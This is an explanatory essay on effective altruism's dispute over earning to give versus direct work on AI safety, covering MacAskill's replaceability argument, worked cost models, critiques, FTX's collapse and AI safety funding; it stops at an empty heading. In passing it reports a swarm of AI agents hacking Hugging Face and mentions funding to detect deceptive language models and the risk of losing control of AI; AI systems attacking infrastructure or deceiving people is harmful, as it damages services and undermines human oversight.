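# Earning to give or working on AI risk: effective altruism's dispute and the effect of the FTX collapse

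## Effective altruism, AI risk and the two ways to help

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then tries to act on the answer. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, reports that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries have applied its ideas. Many of them think advanced artificial intelligence could do more damage than any other problem they might work on. They agree less about what someone with that worry should do. One option is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating a large part of the income. The other is direct work, which means working on the problem oneself. Effective altruists were already arguing about this before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse almost immediately removed a large funder of AI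 safety, who was also the most famous person to have earned to give.

### From charity evaluation to whole careers

The movement's philosophical starting point is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that a child's distance from you makes no difference to your duty to help. Peter Unger made a similar case in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). According to *History of EA*, arguments of this kind led the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to charities they think highly effective. Ord started it in 2009, and the published version of a 2016 conference talk by Ord and MacAskill dates the start of the effective altruism community to the same year.

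Two years earlier, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few. It estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. If the gap is anything like that wide, choosing where to give matters far more than giving a little extra.

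80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group named after the length of a working life, launched quietly in Oxford in February 2011 and shifted the discussion there from charity to what one should do with one's life as a whole. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), which the philosopher William MacAskill based on his old emails, describes what followed. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, where MacAskill was then managing director, needed a name for a joint legal parent. The usual term for people committed to these ideas was a joking one, "super-hardcore do-gooder". On 5 December 2011 about seventeen people voted on the name and chose Centre for Effective Altruism over options such as Rational Altruist Community and Big Visions Network, though MacAskill had expected it to be used only in paperwork.

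### Why part of the movement put AI first

Effective altruists usually compare problems by how large they are, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how much other people already do about them. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, uses the same criteria to choose its causes. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The last criterion, neglectedness, rests on diminishing returns. All else equal, an extra dollar or working year achieves more on a problem that few others fund or work on.

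Malaria, factory farming and pandemic preparedness all score well on these criteria, and many effective altruists work on them and never on AI. Putting AI first requires further premises. One is that AI systems could match or exceed people at every task within decades, perhaps sooner. Another is that this could go very badly, because a small group might use such systems to seize power or people might lose control of them. AI safety is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent such serious harm, and alignment research is the part of it that tries to make AI systems act on human values.

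Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an early source of the idea. It argued that even a delay in technological progress could prevent an enormous number of future lives. Extinction would prevent even more. Suppose, for illustration, that a project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the project would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Including a hundred future generations of the same size raises the figure to more than 800,000.

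The final argument for focusing on AI risk is that it is neglected. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands and possibly millions of people work to make AI more powerful.

The weakest part of this reasoning is tractability, the question of whether extra effort achieves anything. GiveWell can estimate the cost of saving a life from malaria, but nobody can observe whether a grant lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million, or at all. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative when the goal is to make a global catastrophe less likely, and it relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Without reliable estimates, it is much harder to choose between donating and working. Someone who cares about malaria can work out roughly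 how many nets a banker's donations buy and ask whether her own labour would do more good. Someone who cares about AI risk has to rely on somebody's judgement of what a year of research is worth in dollars, and those judgements differ enormously.

### The terms of the argument

Earning to give means choosing a job largely in order to donate part of the pay. A mathematics graduate who would have been happy to teach is earning to give if she joins a trading firm so that she can give away half her pay. A surgeon who donates a tenth of his salary is earning to give only if he took up surgery largely in order to donate.

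Direct work is a job whose own output addresses the problem. A cook in a soup kitchen does direct work on hunger, while a neighbour who pays for the vegetables does not. In AI safety, the term covers researchers, policy staff and grantmakers, who find and judge projects and decide which receive philanthropic money. Grantmaking counts as direct work, even though it deals in money, because grantmakers contribute their time and judgement.

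Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. If three other bystanders have already called an ambulance, your call has almost no counterfactual impact, however badly the patient needs help. Effective altruists apply the same test to jobs, where the next-best applicant might have done nearly as well, and to donations, where a big foundation might have provided the money anyway.

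Marginal value is what one more unit of something adds to what is already there. A field needs both money and people, so the marginal value of each depends on how much of the other it has. A research group with funds for ten salaries but only six suitable applicants would gain a great deal from a seventh applicant and nothing from funds for an eleventh salary. Effective altruists would call this group talent-constrained, because extra suitable people would add more than extra money. If it had fifteen suitable applicants and the same budget, it would be funding-constrained, because extra money would add more.

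A foundation with more applications than money sets a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. When a large new donor arrives, the bar tends to fall, and projects that previously seemed too weak get funded. The good a small donor does therefore depends a lot on what large donors are doing.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Most of the philanthropic history involves one organisation, Coefficient Giving. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It researches causes, makes grants and advises other wealthy donors, and it has funded AI safety since 2015. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported record total giving of over $1 billion across all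 causes in 2025, a rise of more than 50 percent. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money, although other donors gave more than $200 million of the 2025 total.

Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the rest. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This money supports groups including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped start. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI turned to Redwood after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July.

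Other foundations also fund AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences has offered between $300,000 and $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. It also gave three Ohio State researchers a $500,000 grant for AI safety, according to the university's *Event Recap*.

People who want to give smaller sums often use a pooled fund, in which a few grantmakers review applications and distribute many donors' money. The best-known in this field was the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in early, small and speculative projects. EA Funds, which hosted it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. Coefficient Giving's August 2026 commitments were roughly ten times that nine-year total. A small fund can still be useful because many large funders do not handle $25,000 requests, and a first grant of that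 size can decide whether a pilot happens.

The fund's managers have decided to step back and are closing it. They explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that donors had trusted them in particular, so they thought it right to close the fund rather than hand it to others. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with new full-time staff and about $1 million to begin with.

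EA Funds argues that giving through a pooled fund is usually better than choosing organisations yourself, because a lone donor hears mostly about organisations with good publicity, and those least need more money. EA Funds has an interest in this conclusion because it is asking for donations. The argument is still plausible, and EA Funds acknowledges that some well-connected donors can beat a fund.

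Individual donors can get outside help with this from Giving What We Can, which runs a giving pledge and also checks whether funds and charity researchers are good enough for donors to rely on. It does not treat its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund as valid for the new fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* also notes that the advisory group Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. A person of ordinary means who wants to give to AI safety on expert advice therefore has fewer vetted options in 2026 than a year earlier, although the largest funder is spending more than ever.

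80,000 Hours publishes research on which careers do the most good and advises people individually. It recommended earning to give in its early years and later steered most readers towards direct work, so the changes in its advice are a fair guide to the wider debate.

The remaining funders are the AI companies themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had alignment teams, which people from effective altruism helped to start, and the companies pay these researchers, so charities don't have to. Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy is needed in this area because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, since a company collects the rewards of a faster product while the public bears much of the risk. Company jobs can also combine the two ways to help, because someone who does safety research at Anthropic and holds its shares may also become a large donor.

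### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, born in 1992, studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. In late 2017, around the time he worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. He said he meant to give away the vast majority of the profits, and for a time he was the richest person in the world under 30. His foundation opened a grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay because Alameda had used customers' money. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to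 25 years in prison in March 2024.

### A dispute over proportions

Almost nobody has held that everyone should donate, or that everyone should do direct work. Either rule would defeat itself, because a movement needs both people to do the work and money to pay them. *Effective altruism in depth* recommends both careers and donations. When 80,000 Hours became less enthusiastic about earning to give in 2015, it still thought that a small proportion of people should do it for the long term.

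People disagree about how large that proportion should be and who belongs in it. These are separate questions, so an adviser might be sure that AI safety needs people more than money and still tell a gifted trader with no taste for research to keep trading. Much depends on facts about the person that no general argument can settle, such as how much she could earn and how good a researcher she would be.

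The answer also depends on what everybody else is doing, which can change faster than people can change careers. A student who looked at AI safety funding in the summer of 2022 would have seen two very rich funders and reasonably concluded that the field hardly needed her donations. By Christmas one of those funders was gone, and she might have been a few months into a doctorate that would take years.

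The main dates are these:

- 2011: 80,000 Hours launches in February, and the December vote gives effective altruism its name.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety, and 80,000 Hours plays down earning to give.
- February 2022: the FTX Future Fund opens.
- November 2022: FTX goes bankrupt, and the Future Fund's staff resign.
- November 2023: a jury in New York convicts Bankman-Fried.
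- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and opens its funds to other donors.
- 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund closes, while Coefficient Giving heads for over $1 billion in AI safety commitments.
- November 2026: the planned date of Anthropic's stock listing, which would make many of its employees large prospective donors.

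## The argument for earning to give

The case for earning to give grew out of an argument about poverty. In his 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer describes a man who walks past a drowning toddler because a rescue would muddy his suit. Singer uses the case to argue that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle mainly challenges what people do with money they already have, but in 1996 Peter Unger extended it to money they could earn. He wrote that academics who could earn far more in business would do well to move there and give away most of the extra income, and that morality might even require this.

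Unger made the suggestion in passing. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, developed it into a full argument and left out the talk of duty. He sets aside how much sacrifice morality can demand and asks only which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose. His main conclusion is that taking a well-paid, morally innocuous job and donating is typically better than working for a charity. His examples of innocuous jobs include engineering, pharmacy and flying planes.

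He had already made the case in public in late 2011, at the height of the Occupy protests, in an Oxford talk called "Want an ethical career? Become a banker". In May 2013 The Washington Post profiled some people who were earning to give. Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate, wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, shared a home with three roommates and gave money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which then estimated that $2,500 could save a life. At that price, donating half of a $100,000 salary would save 20 lives a year. At GiveWell's current estimate of $5,500, it would save about nine.

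The article also included people outside finance. Jeff Kaufman, a developer at Google, and his wife, Julia Wise, said they had lived on $10,000 in 2012 and gave away at least 45 percent of their income. Singer told the newspaper that earning to give was a more ethical choice than his own career, because most philosophy professors make little difference compared with whoever would otherwise have had the job. MacAskill and Toby Ord did not think earning to give was the best choice for most people, and neither planned to do it himself. MacAskill thought he could do more by influencing others.

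### The premises

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or she can take a job that pays $150,000 on average, donate $100,000 of it, and live on the same $50,000.

Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. Charity jobs attract plenty of applicants, so if she turns the job down, the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine. Her counterfactual impact would then be one life a week. The replaceability argument also compares Sophie with whoever would take the lucrative job in her place. That person would probably give away very little, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are money that charities would not otherwise have received.

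MacAskill adds that money can go wherever it does the most good. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries achieve 60 times as much as the median programme with the same resources. Donors can choose the best programmes without being limited to places with vacancies, as doctors are. Over a 30-year career, donors should also expect new evidence about which problems matter most, and redirecting donations is much easier than retraining.

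The last argument is the difference in pay. Sophie's $100,000 covers the salaries of two doctors, one to take her place and one more.

MacAskill multiplies these advantages. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have employed her, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. On these guesses, donating does 40 times as much good as working at the charity (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

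The factor of ten is the largest in that calculation, and it may not apply to AI risk. If a graduate has an offer from the research group she would otherwise fund, that factor drops out and the advantage shrinks to four. The other two factors both depend on the supply of good applicants. Funding two more workers is worthwhile only if two good ones are looking for work, and if good applicants are that plentiful, the graduate is also easy to replace. If they are scarce, she is hard to replace and there is nobody to hire with her money, which weakens both parts of the case for donating.

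### The comparison in numbers

The argument reduces to a comparison between two quantities, which we can measure per year:

*Direct value = own output − the replacement's output*

*Donation value = (dollars given × value of the marginal dollar) − harm done by the job*

The replacement is the next-best applicant for the same job, and an extra dollar donated does roughly as much good as a dollar in a grant that only just qualifies for funding. Strictly, only donations beyond what the next person in the high-paying job would have given should count.

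Suppose a mathematician has offers from an AI safety group and a trading firm. All the figures here are invented. We can measure the value of both jobs in dollars donated to the best AI safety projects that still lack funds. A well-informed grantmaker would give up $500,000 of grant money to get a year of her research. As a trader, she would earn $300,000 and donate half, and her trading would do harm equivalent to $10,000. Earning to give would therefore be worth $150,000 − $10,000, or $140,000.

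If the second-best candidate for the research post would do 90 percent as well, her direct value is $500,000 − $450,000, or $50,000. She should trade. The answer changes as the second-best candidate gets worse:

| Second-best candidate's output, as a share of hers | Direct value | Donation value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50,000 | $140,000 | Trading |
| 80% | $100,000 | $140,000 | Trading |
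| 72% | $140,000 | $140,000 | Tie |
| 50% | $250,000 | $140,000 | Research |
| Nobody suitable, post stays empty | $400,000 | $140,000 | Research |

I assume her salary would be $100,000. The bottom row is $400,000 because a group that hires nobody can spend that money on something else.

The two options tie when the gap between the two candidates is 28 percent, but that threshold depends heavily on the other figures. If the grantmaker valued a year of her research at $5 million, a gap of 2.8 percent would favour research. At a valuation of $140,000 or less, research could never come out ahead. If a rich new donor made the marginal dollar half as useful, the value of her donation would fall to $65,000 and the options would tie at 13 percent.

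### How good is the second-best candidate?

80,000 Hours initially used replaceability to argue for earning to give, but later decided that people were relying on it too heavily. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that the argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Even if it does, the replacement is its second choice, and probably a much weaker one at organisations that complain about how hard it is to hire. 80,000 Hours suggested that candidates ask the employer what it would do if they turned the job down.

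In the post, 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes implying that the direct impact of a job is typically close to zero, and for being slow to correct people who repeated this. It feared that it had put some of them off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

It still thought that donations were mostly additional, because so few people give away 30 percent or more of their income. But it now called replaceability a relatively weak reason to earn to give, and instead stressed that some people are unusually good at making money, that money is flexible, that good research exists on where to give it, and that well-paid jobs often teach useful skills. The point about research applies much more to bednets than to AI safety. GiveWell's *Our take on "earning to give"* (2013) raised the further difficulty that people's talents differ, while their dollars are all the same.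 General advice is therefore easier to produce about giving than about careers.

Filling a post also affects other jobs. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, had worked on this problem as a student. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because the replacement would otherwise be doing other work. When the mathematician takes the research post, the second-best candidate takes another job and displaces somebody, who displaces somebody else.

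Suppose again that the person the mathematician displaced would have done her job 90 percent as well, so that her taking it adds $50,000 worth of good. He joins another safety group and does $60,000 more good there than the person who would otherwise have had that job. That person moves to a third group and adds $40,000 in the same way. The chain is worth $150,000 in total, so research now beats trading even though the mathematician was easy to replace. If the first person displaced had left AI safety to sell software, the total would have been only $50,000. Nobody can trace these chains in practice, but leaving them out biases the comparison against direct work whenever the people displaced stay in the field.

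### Whether the donations arrive

The example also assumes that the mathematician gets the trading job, keeps it, and goes on giving away half her pay. MacAskill discusses three ways this could go wrong. She might fail to get a lucrative job, burn out in one she hates, or adopt her colleagues' values and keep the money. The columnist David Brooks raised the last worry in The New York Times in 2013. MacAskill suggests joining a community of like-minded people, announcing the plan so publicly that backing out would be embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed. He also suggests trying the plan for a year or two, since he thinks moving from a lucrative job to a charity is relatively easy.

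Survey data suggest that few people give on the scale the argument assumes. In the 2020 EA Survey, the median respondent who reported earning to give donated 4.58 percent of income, or about $2,000, and only around 30 percent of this group gave at least a tenth. The median donation across all respondents was $528, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 donation data*. Even among people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10 percent of their income, the median gift was 7.22 percent, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 donation data*.

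If the mathematician gave 4.58 percent of her $300,000, she would donate $13,740. Subtracting $10,000 for the harm would leave $3,740, and research would be the better choice if the second-best candidate were just one percent worse than she is.

That is too pessimistic as a forecast for a committed trader, because many respondents were new to the movement, some pledge-takers were students, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as earning to give. The median is also a poor guide to the total. In 2019, 1.3 percent of donors gave 60 percent of all the money that respondents reported, or about $6.4 million. Earning to give helps the movement mainly through a few very large donors, so a person who chooses it is partly betting on becoming one of them. Bankman-Fried took this kind of reasoning about long odds much further than most people did.

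### Harmful jobs and integrity

MacAskill also defends the bolder claim that it is often better to earn and donate through a morally controversial career than through an innocuous one that pays less. His examples of controversial careers are jobs such as working for an oil company or speculating on wheat, which may make food prices less stable for the poor.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the obvious problem case in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife's job is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, but George opposes such weapons. In the retelling in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, the older man replies that refusing won't make the job go away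 and that the next candidate would do the research with more enthusiasm.

If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates Williams's two objections to this reasoning. The first is that utilitarianism holds George responsible for what other people do. The second is that George can't think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. His opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life, and he would have to drop it because of what some other chemist might do.

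MacAskill accepts that George has a strong reason to refuse, but he thinks most graduates are not in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against working in finance or oil, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, may loathe oil companies because the people who work there usually make climate change worse. If she could do more to limit climate change by taking an oil company's salary and donating it, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her commitment. He gives the real example of Friedrich Engels, who worked at a family firm he hated to support Karl Marx.

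This answer works for the campaigner only if her concern is the total amount of damage. George might care instead about not making weapons himself, and no fact about the next candidate would show that to be a mistake. Engels's example proves that a person can keep his integrity in a job he finds repellent, but not that someone who refuses such a job is confused.

MacAskill relies on replaceability again to address harm itself. If Sophie becomes an oil engineer, she leaves other people worse off only if she causes more emissions than the engineer who would otherwise have had her job, and she might cause fewer. The wheat speculator is a harder case because her trades would hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill argues that she foresees the harm without intending it, and that large enough donations can outweigh it. He compares both cases to that of Oskar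 Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately mismanaged them, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

In the formula, this means counting only the extra harm a person does compared with her replacement. 80,000 Hours rejected this shortcut in its 2015 post. Even if half of the harm would have happened anyway, she still causes the other half, which is a lot of harm if the total is large.

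*If you want to do the most good* (2015), a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, objected that replaceability sets no limit on what a person may do, since a drug dealer can also say that someone worse would take his place. MacAskill rules out such careers, which he calls reprehensible. He says that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to pursue one, and that doing so might damage the whole idea of earning to give. The post answered that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, and that bankers had a bad reputation too.

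In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that reprehensible jobs involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, while controversial jobs at most contribute indirectly to bad effects. The post's writer replied with the example of ten hitmen who murder someone by each giving him a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. It seems wrong to excuse each hitman because his own dose was harmless. The example shows that indirect harm can be serious, but Chappell's distinction still holds in most cases, because the hitmen intend the death and speculators normally don't intend hunger.

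80,000 Hours later set stricter limits in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill helped to write. The article advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater. Such a job may violate people's rights, and it may damage the worker's character and her movement's reputation. People who think they are doing wrong for the greater good have usually overestimated the good. Most professional philosophers don't hold that only consequences matter. There is also often a similar, harmless job that pays almost as well.

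The article allows exceptions. As a rough test, the benefits plausibly outweigh the moral objections if one can be highly confident that they are 100 times the harms. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to bednets saves about nine lives a year at GiveWell's estimate, so to pass this test her work could cause no more than about one death every eleven years. Below that ratio, 80,000 Hours holds that there is normally a reason to refuse the work if the harm is a means to the good end, the people harmed have not consented, or the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

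Donors to AI safety will rarely pass the 100-to-1 test, because they can't be highly confident of what their grants achieve. They then have to answer the further questions, and a banker who commits fraud fails those because her customers did not consent and taking their money is the means to her end.

### The political objection

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan repeats his comparison between a doctor who saves the equivalent of 300 lives over 40 years in a poor country and a financier who saves about 580 by giving $50,000 a year to bednets. She objects less to the arithmetic than to MacAskill's treatment of the world as a fixed background against which one person makes careful choices. He says little about why the financier is rich and the families who receive the nets are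 poor, and she lists debt, trade, war and the exploitation of labour among the causes he leaves out.

She also doubts that his method could ever recommend changing those things. MacAskill helped an Oxford student estimate the value of going into politics at £8 million, based on how often similar students had become members of parliament. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which nobody could calculate. People who choose careers by calculation will therefore tend to pick careers whose value can be estimated.

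MacAskill's paper says that the argument for earning to give holds for almost any cause, including anti-capitalism, and Srinivasan herself brings up Engels to make the same point. MacAskill also acknowledges that his conclusion depends on extreme inequality, which he wants donors to help end. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had written earlier in 2015 that effective altruists are not against systemic change. On the movement's forum, the opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called Srinivasan's review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and urged readers to learn from it. These replies show that effective altruists are free to fund political change, but not how they would compare it with bednets, which was Srinivasan's question.

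The difficulty with numbers that Srinivasan raises also applies to AI risk. Her main example is the longtermist case for preventing extinction, in a version that counts 10^52 possible future people. She thinks people can use a method this flexible to reach the conclusions they want, and she notes how well it suits technologists who would like their work to be supremely important. Her argument doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. The same weakness appears on a smaller scale in the mathematician's choice, where an optimistic guess about the value of a year's research is enough to reverse the answer. Refusing to guess wouldn't help the mathematician, who still has to accept one of the two offers.

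Srinivasan also remarks that these calculations assume everyone else will act as usual. That is reasonable for one graduate making a private decision, but much less so for an organisation that advises a whole movement. If one promising researcher goes into trading, the safety group hires its second choice, but if fifty do, it may have to hire its fifty-first, and the gap in the table could be far wider than 28 percent.

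## Why career advice moved from donating to working on AI risk

In July 2015 MacAskill asked the 80,000 Hours team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers were 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. He published this straw poll to correct a common belief that 80,000 Hours mainly promoted earning to give. He thought most people should go into politics, policy, research, entrepreneurship or jobs at organisations that do a lot of good.

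He took some of the blame for the belief, because 80,000 Hours had led its early marketing with earning to give and hadn't pushed back when journalists wanted to write about it. But the team had also changed its mind. It had previously thought that at least a large proportion of people should earn to give long term.

Several of MacAskill's reasons for this shift concerned money. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years, and a few people earning to give could each already pay several other people's salaries. AI safety had been an extremely niche subject two years earlier, but donors including Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were now putting millions of dollars into it. MacAskill also thought that many people want to do good only in ways that fit a career they already enjoy, and that earning to give suits them well. People willing to take any job could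 therefore do more good in jobs those people would refuse.

He added two caveats. Anyone who thought cash transfers to very poor people were among the best uses of money would probably want more than 10 percent of graduates to earn to give. The shortage of people might also be temporary, if small fields such as AI safety started new activities that absorbed much more money.

### Todd's argument about talent gaps

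Four months later Todd made the case at length in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He called the focus on money one of the movement's more serious mistakes. He said it arose because effective altruism began with people who asked how to spend money well, so they looked for and found problems that money could solve.

Todd's example was a post on the movement's forum arguing that 50 to 80 percent of effective altruists should earn to give. The post relied heavily on the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of staff but can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell recommends this charity because it is short of money, not staff. If the post had started from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that had money but struggled to find researchers, it would have reached the opposite conclusion. The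 objection is good, but it also applies to anyone who generalises from organisations that complain about hiring, as Todd partly did.

Todd's evidence on AI safety was more specific. Musk had recently given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Open Philanthropy, which had access to about $8 billion, added only $1 million because it judged that enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but didn't think enough talented people were available. Others doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, and Todd thought the way to persuade them was for a researcher to show some progress.

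One grant round is a small sample, and people write more proposals when they expect funding. Still, it shows what a funder did with its own money, which is better evidence than most of what came later.

Todd thought some causes were short of money rather than people. Charities that campaign against factory farming, for example, had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to hire them. He still recommended earning to give for people who were a very good fit for something like quantitative trading or technology start-ups, were extremely unsure which cause to support, or were already doing well at earning to give.

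### Why a large donor makes workers more valuable

Todd defined a talent-constrained cause more precisely, as one where an additional paid worker with the scarce talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to her salary.

A simple model shows how a large donor can push a field into this state. Suppose that a field's output depends on its yearly budget and its number of skilled workers in the following way:

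*Output = √(budget × workers)*

Doubling both the budget and the workforce doubles the output, while doubling only one of them raises it by about 41 percent. Say the field has $4 million a year and 40 workers, who each cost $100,000. One more worker would increase the workforce by a fortieth. A donor would have to increase the budget by a fortieth, or $100,000, to get the same gain. One more worker is therefore worth $100,000 in donations, and by Todd's definition the field is not talent-constrained.

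A billionaire's funding then raises the budget to $16 million. A fortieth of the budget is now $400,000, so one more worker is worth four times her salary. An extra dollar adds half as much output as it did before, and an extra worker adds twice as much.

Somebody who could donate $150,000 a year, like the trader in the earlier example, should respond to these changes as follows:

| Situation | Budget | Workers | Value of one more worker | Better choice |
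|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4 million | 40 | $100,000 | Donate |
| A large donor arrives | $16 million | 40 | $400,000 | Work in the field |
| Many people join | $16 million | 160 | $100,000 | Donate |
| The large donor leaves | $4 million | 160 | $25,000 | Donate |

Her talents and pay are the same in every row. In the model, she adds to the number of workers. If she instead takes a post that someone else would have filled, her value again depends on how much better she is than that person.

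The third row describes what happens if people follow the advice: the shortage goes away, and donating becomes the better choice again. Todd thought this would take a long time, because money was arriving much faster than people. In 2015 he expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, and Open Philanthropy's giving to rise from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of workers at a similar rate.

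He was right about Open Philanthropy, which was giving $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017. He was probably too optimistic about the other donors. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) includes a survey of 22 large donors who were earning to give. Together they expected to increase their giving from $11.1 million a year to $38.7 million a year in five years.

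### Why organisations did not simply pay more

AI safety was short of people despite being well funded. Todd argued that higher salaries, the usual remedy for a staff shortage, wouldn't help much because researchers need years of training and few people were interested in the subject.

He also argued that AI safety research is hard to supervise. If a donor hires ordinary computer scientists who don't care about the risks of AI, the donor can't easily tell from day to day whether their research is any good, and the researchers may not be able to guess which questions the donor would find important. A donor can check whether a charity has handed out its malaria nets, but a donor to AI safety has to rely on people who share the same aims. Once all of those people have been hired, more money buys much less.

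In 2017 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how they might spend more on attracting talent. One guessed that raising salaries by 50 percent would increase hiring by about 10 percent and total costs by about 30 percent, because existing staff would have to get the rise too. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist". Several worried that current employees would resent better-paid newcomers, and one feared that high salaries would put off donors. Others wanted to raise pay, and one of them thought many good candidates had never heard of the jobs. The shortage therefore existed partly because some nonprofits preferred modest and equal salaries to more applicants.

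### What leaders said a recent hire was worth

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by asking the people who did the hiring. In August 2016 it surveyed 16 organisations for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). It ran a larger survey in August 2017, mostly at a gathering of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California, and received 38 responses. The next year it received 37, which it published in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The respondents came from grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and organisations that build the movement. Three of them each year worked for 80,000 Hours.

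In the best-known question, leaders were asked to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years, and to say how much money the leaders would need today to make up for the loss.

| Type of hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.21 million |

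Typical senior posts included chief executive and director of research, and typical junior ones included research assistant and administrator. The 2018 medians, spread over three years, come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 a year for a junior one.

These figures made donating look weak next to direct work, though less so for junior jobs than many readers may have assumed. By these figures, the trader who gives away $150,000 a year contributes exactly as much as the median junior hire. Most people who said they were earning to give donated a small fraction of that, so for them the comparison favoured direct work, if they could get the job.

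80,000 Hours also asked in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay to bring into the community someone who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million, which seems to support the move towards AI safety jobs. But the answers depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would spend less on similar work that year, and others that it would spend less on global health thirty years later.

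### Why the answers were unreliable

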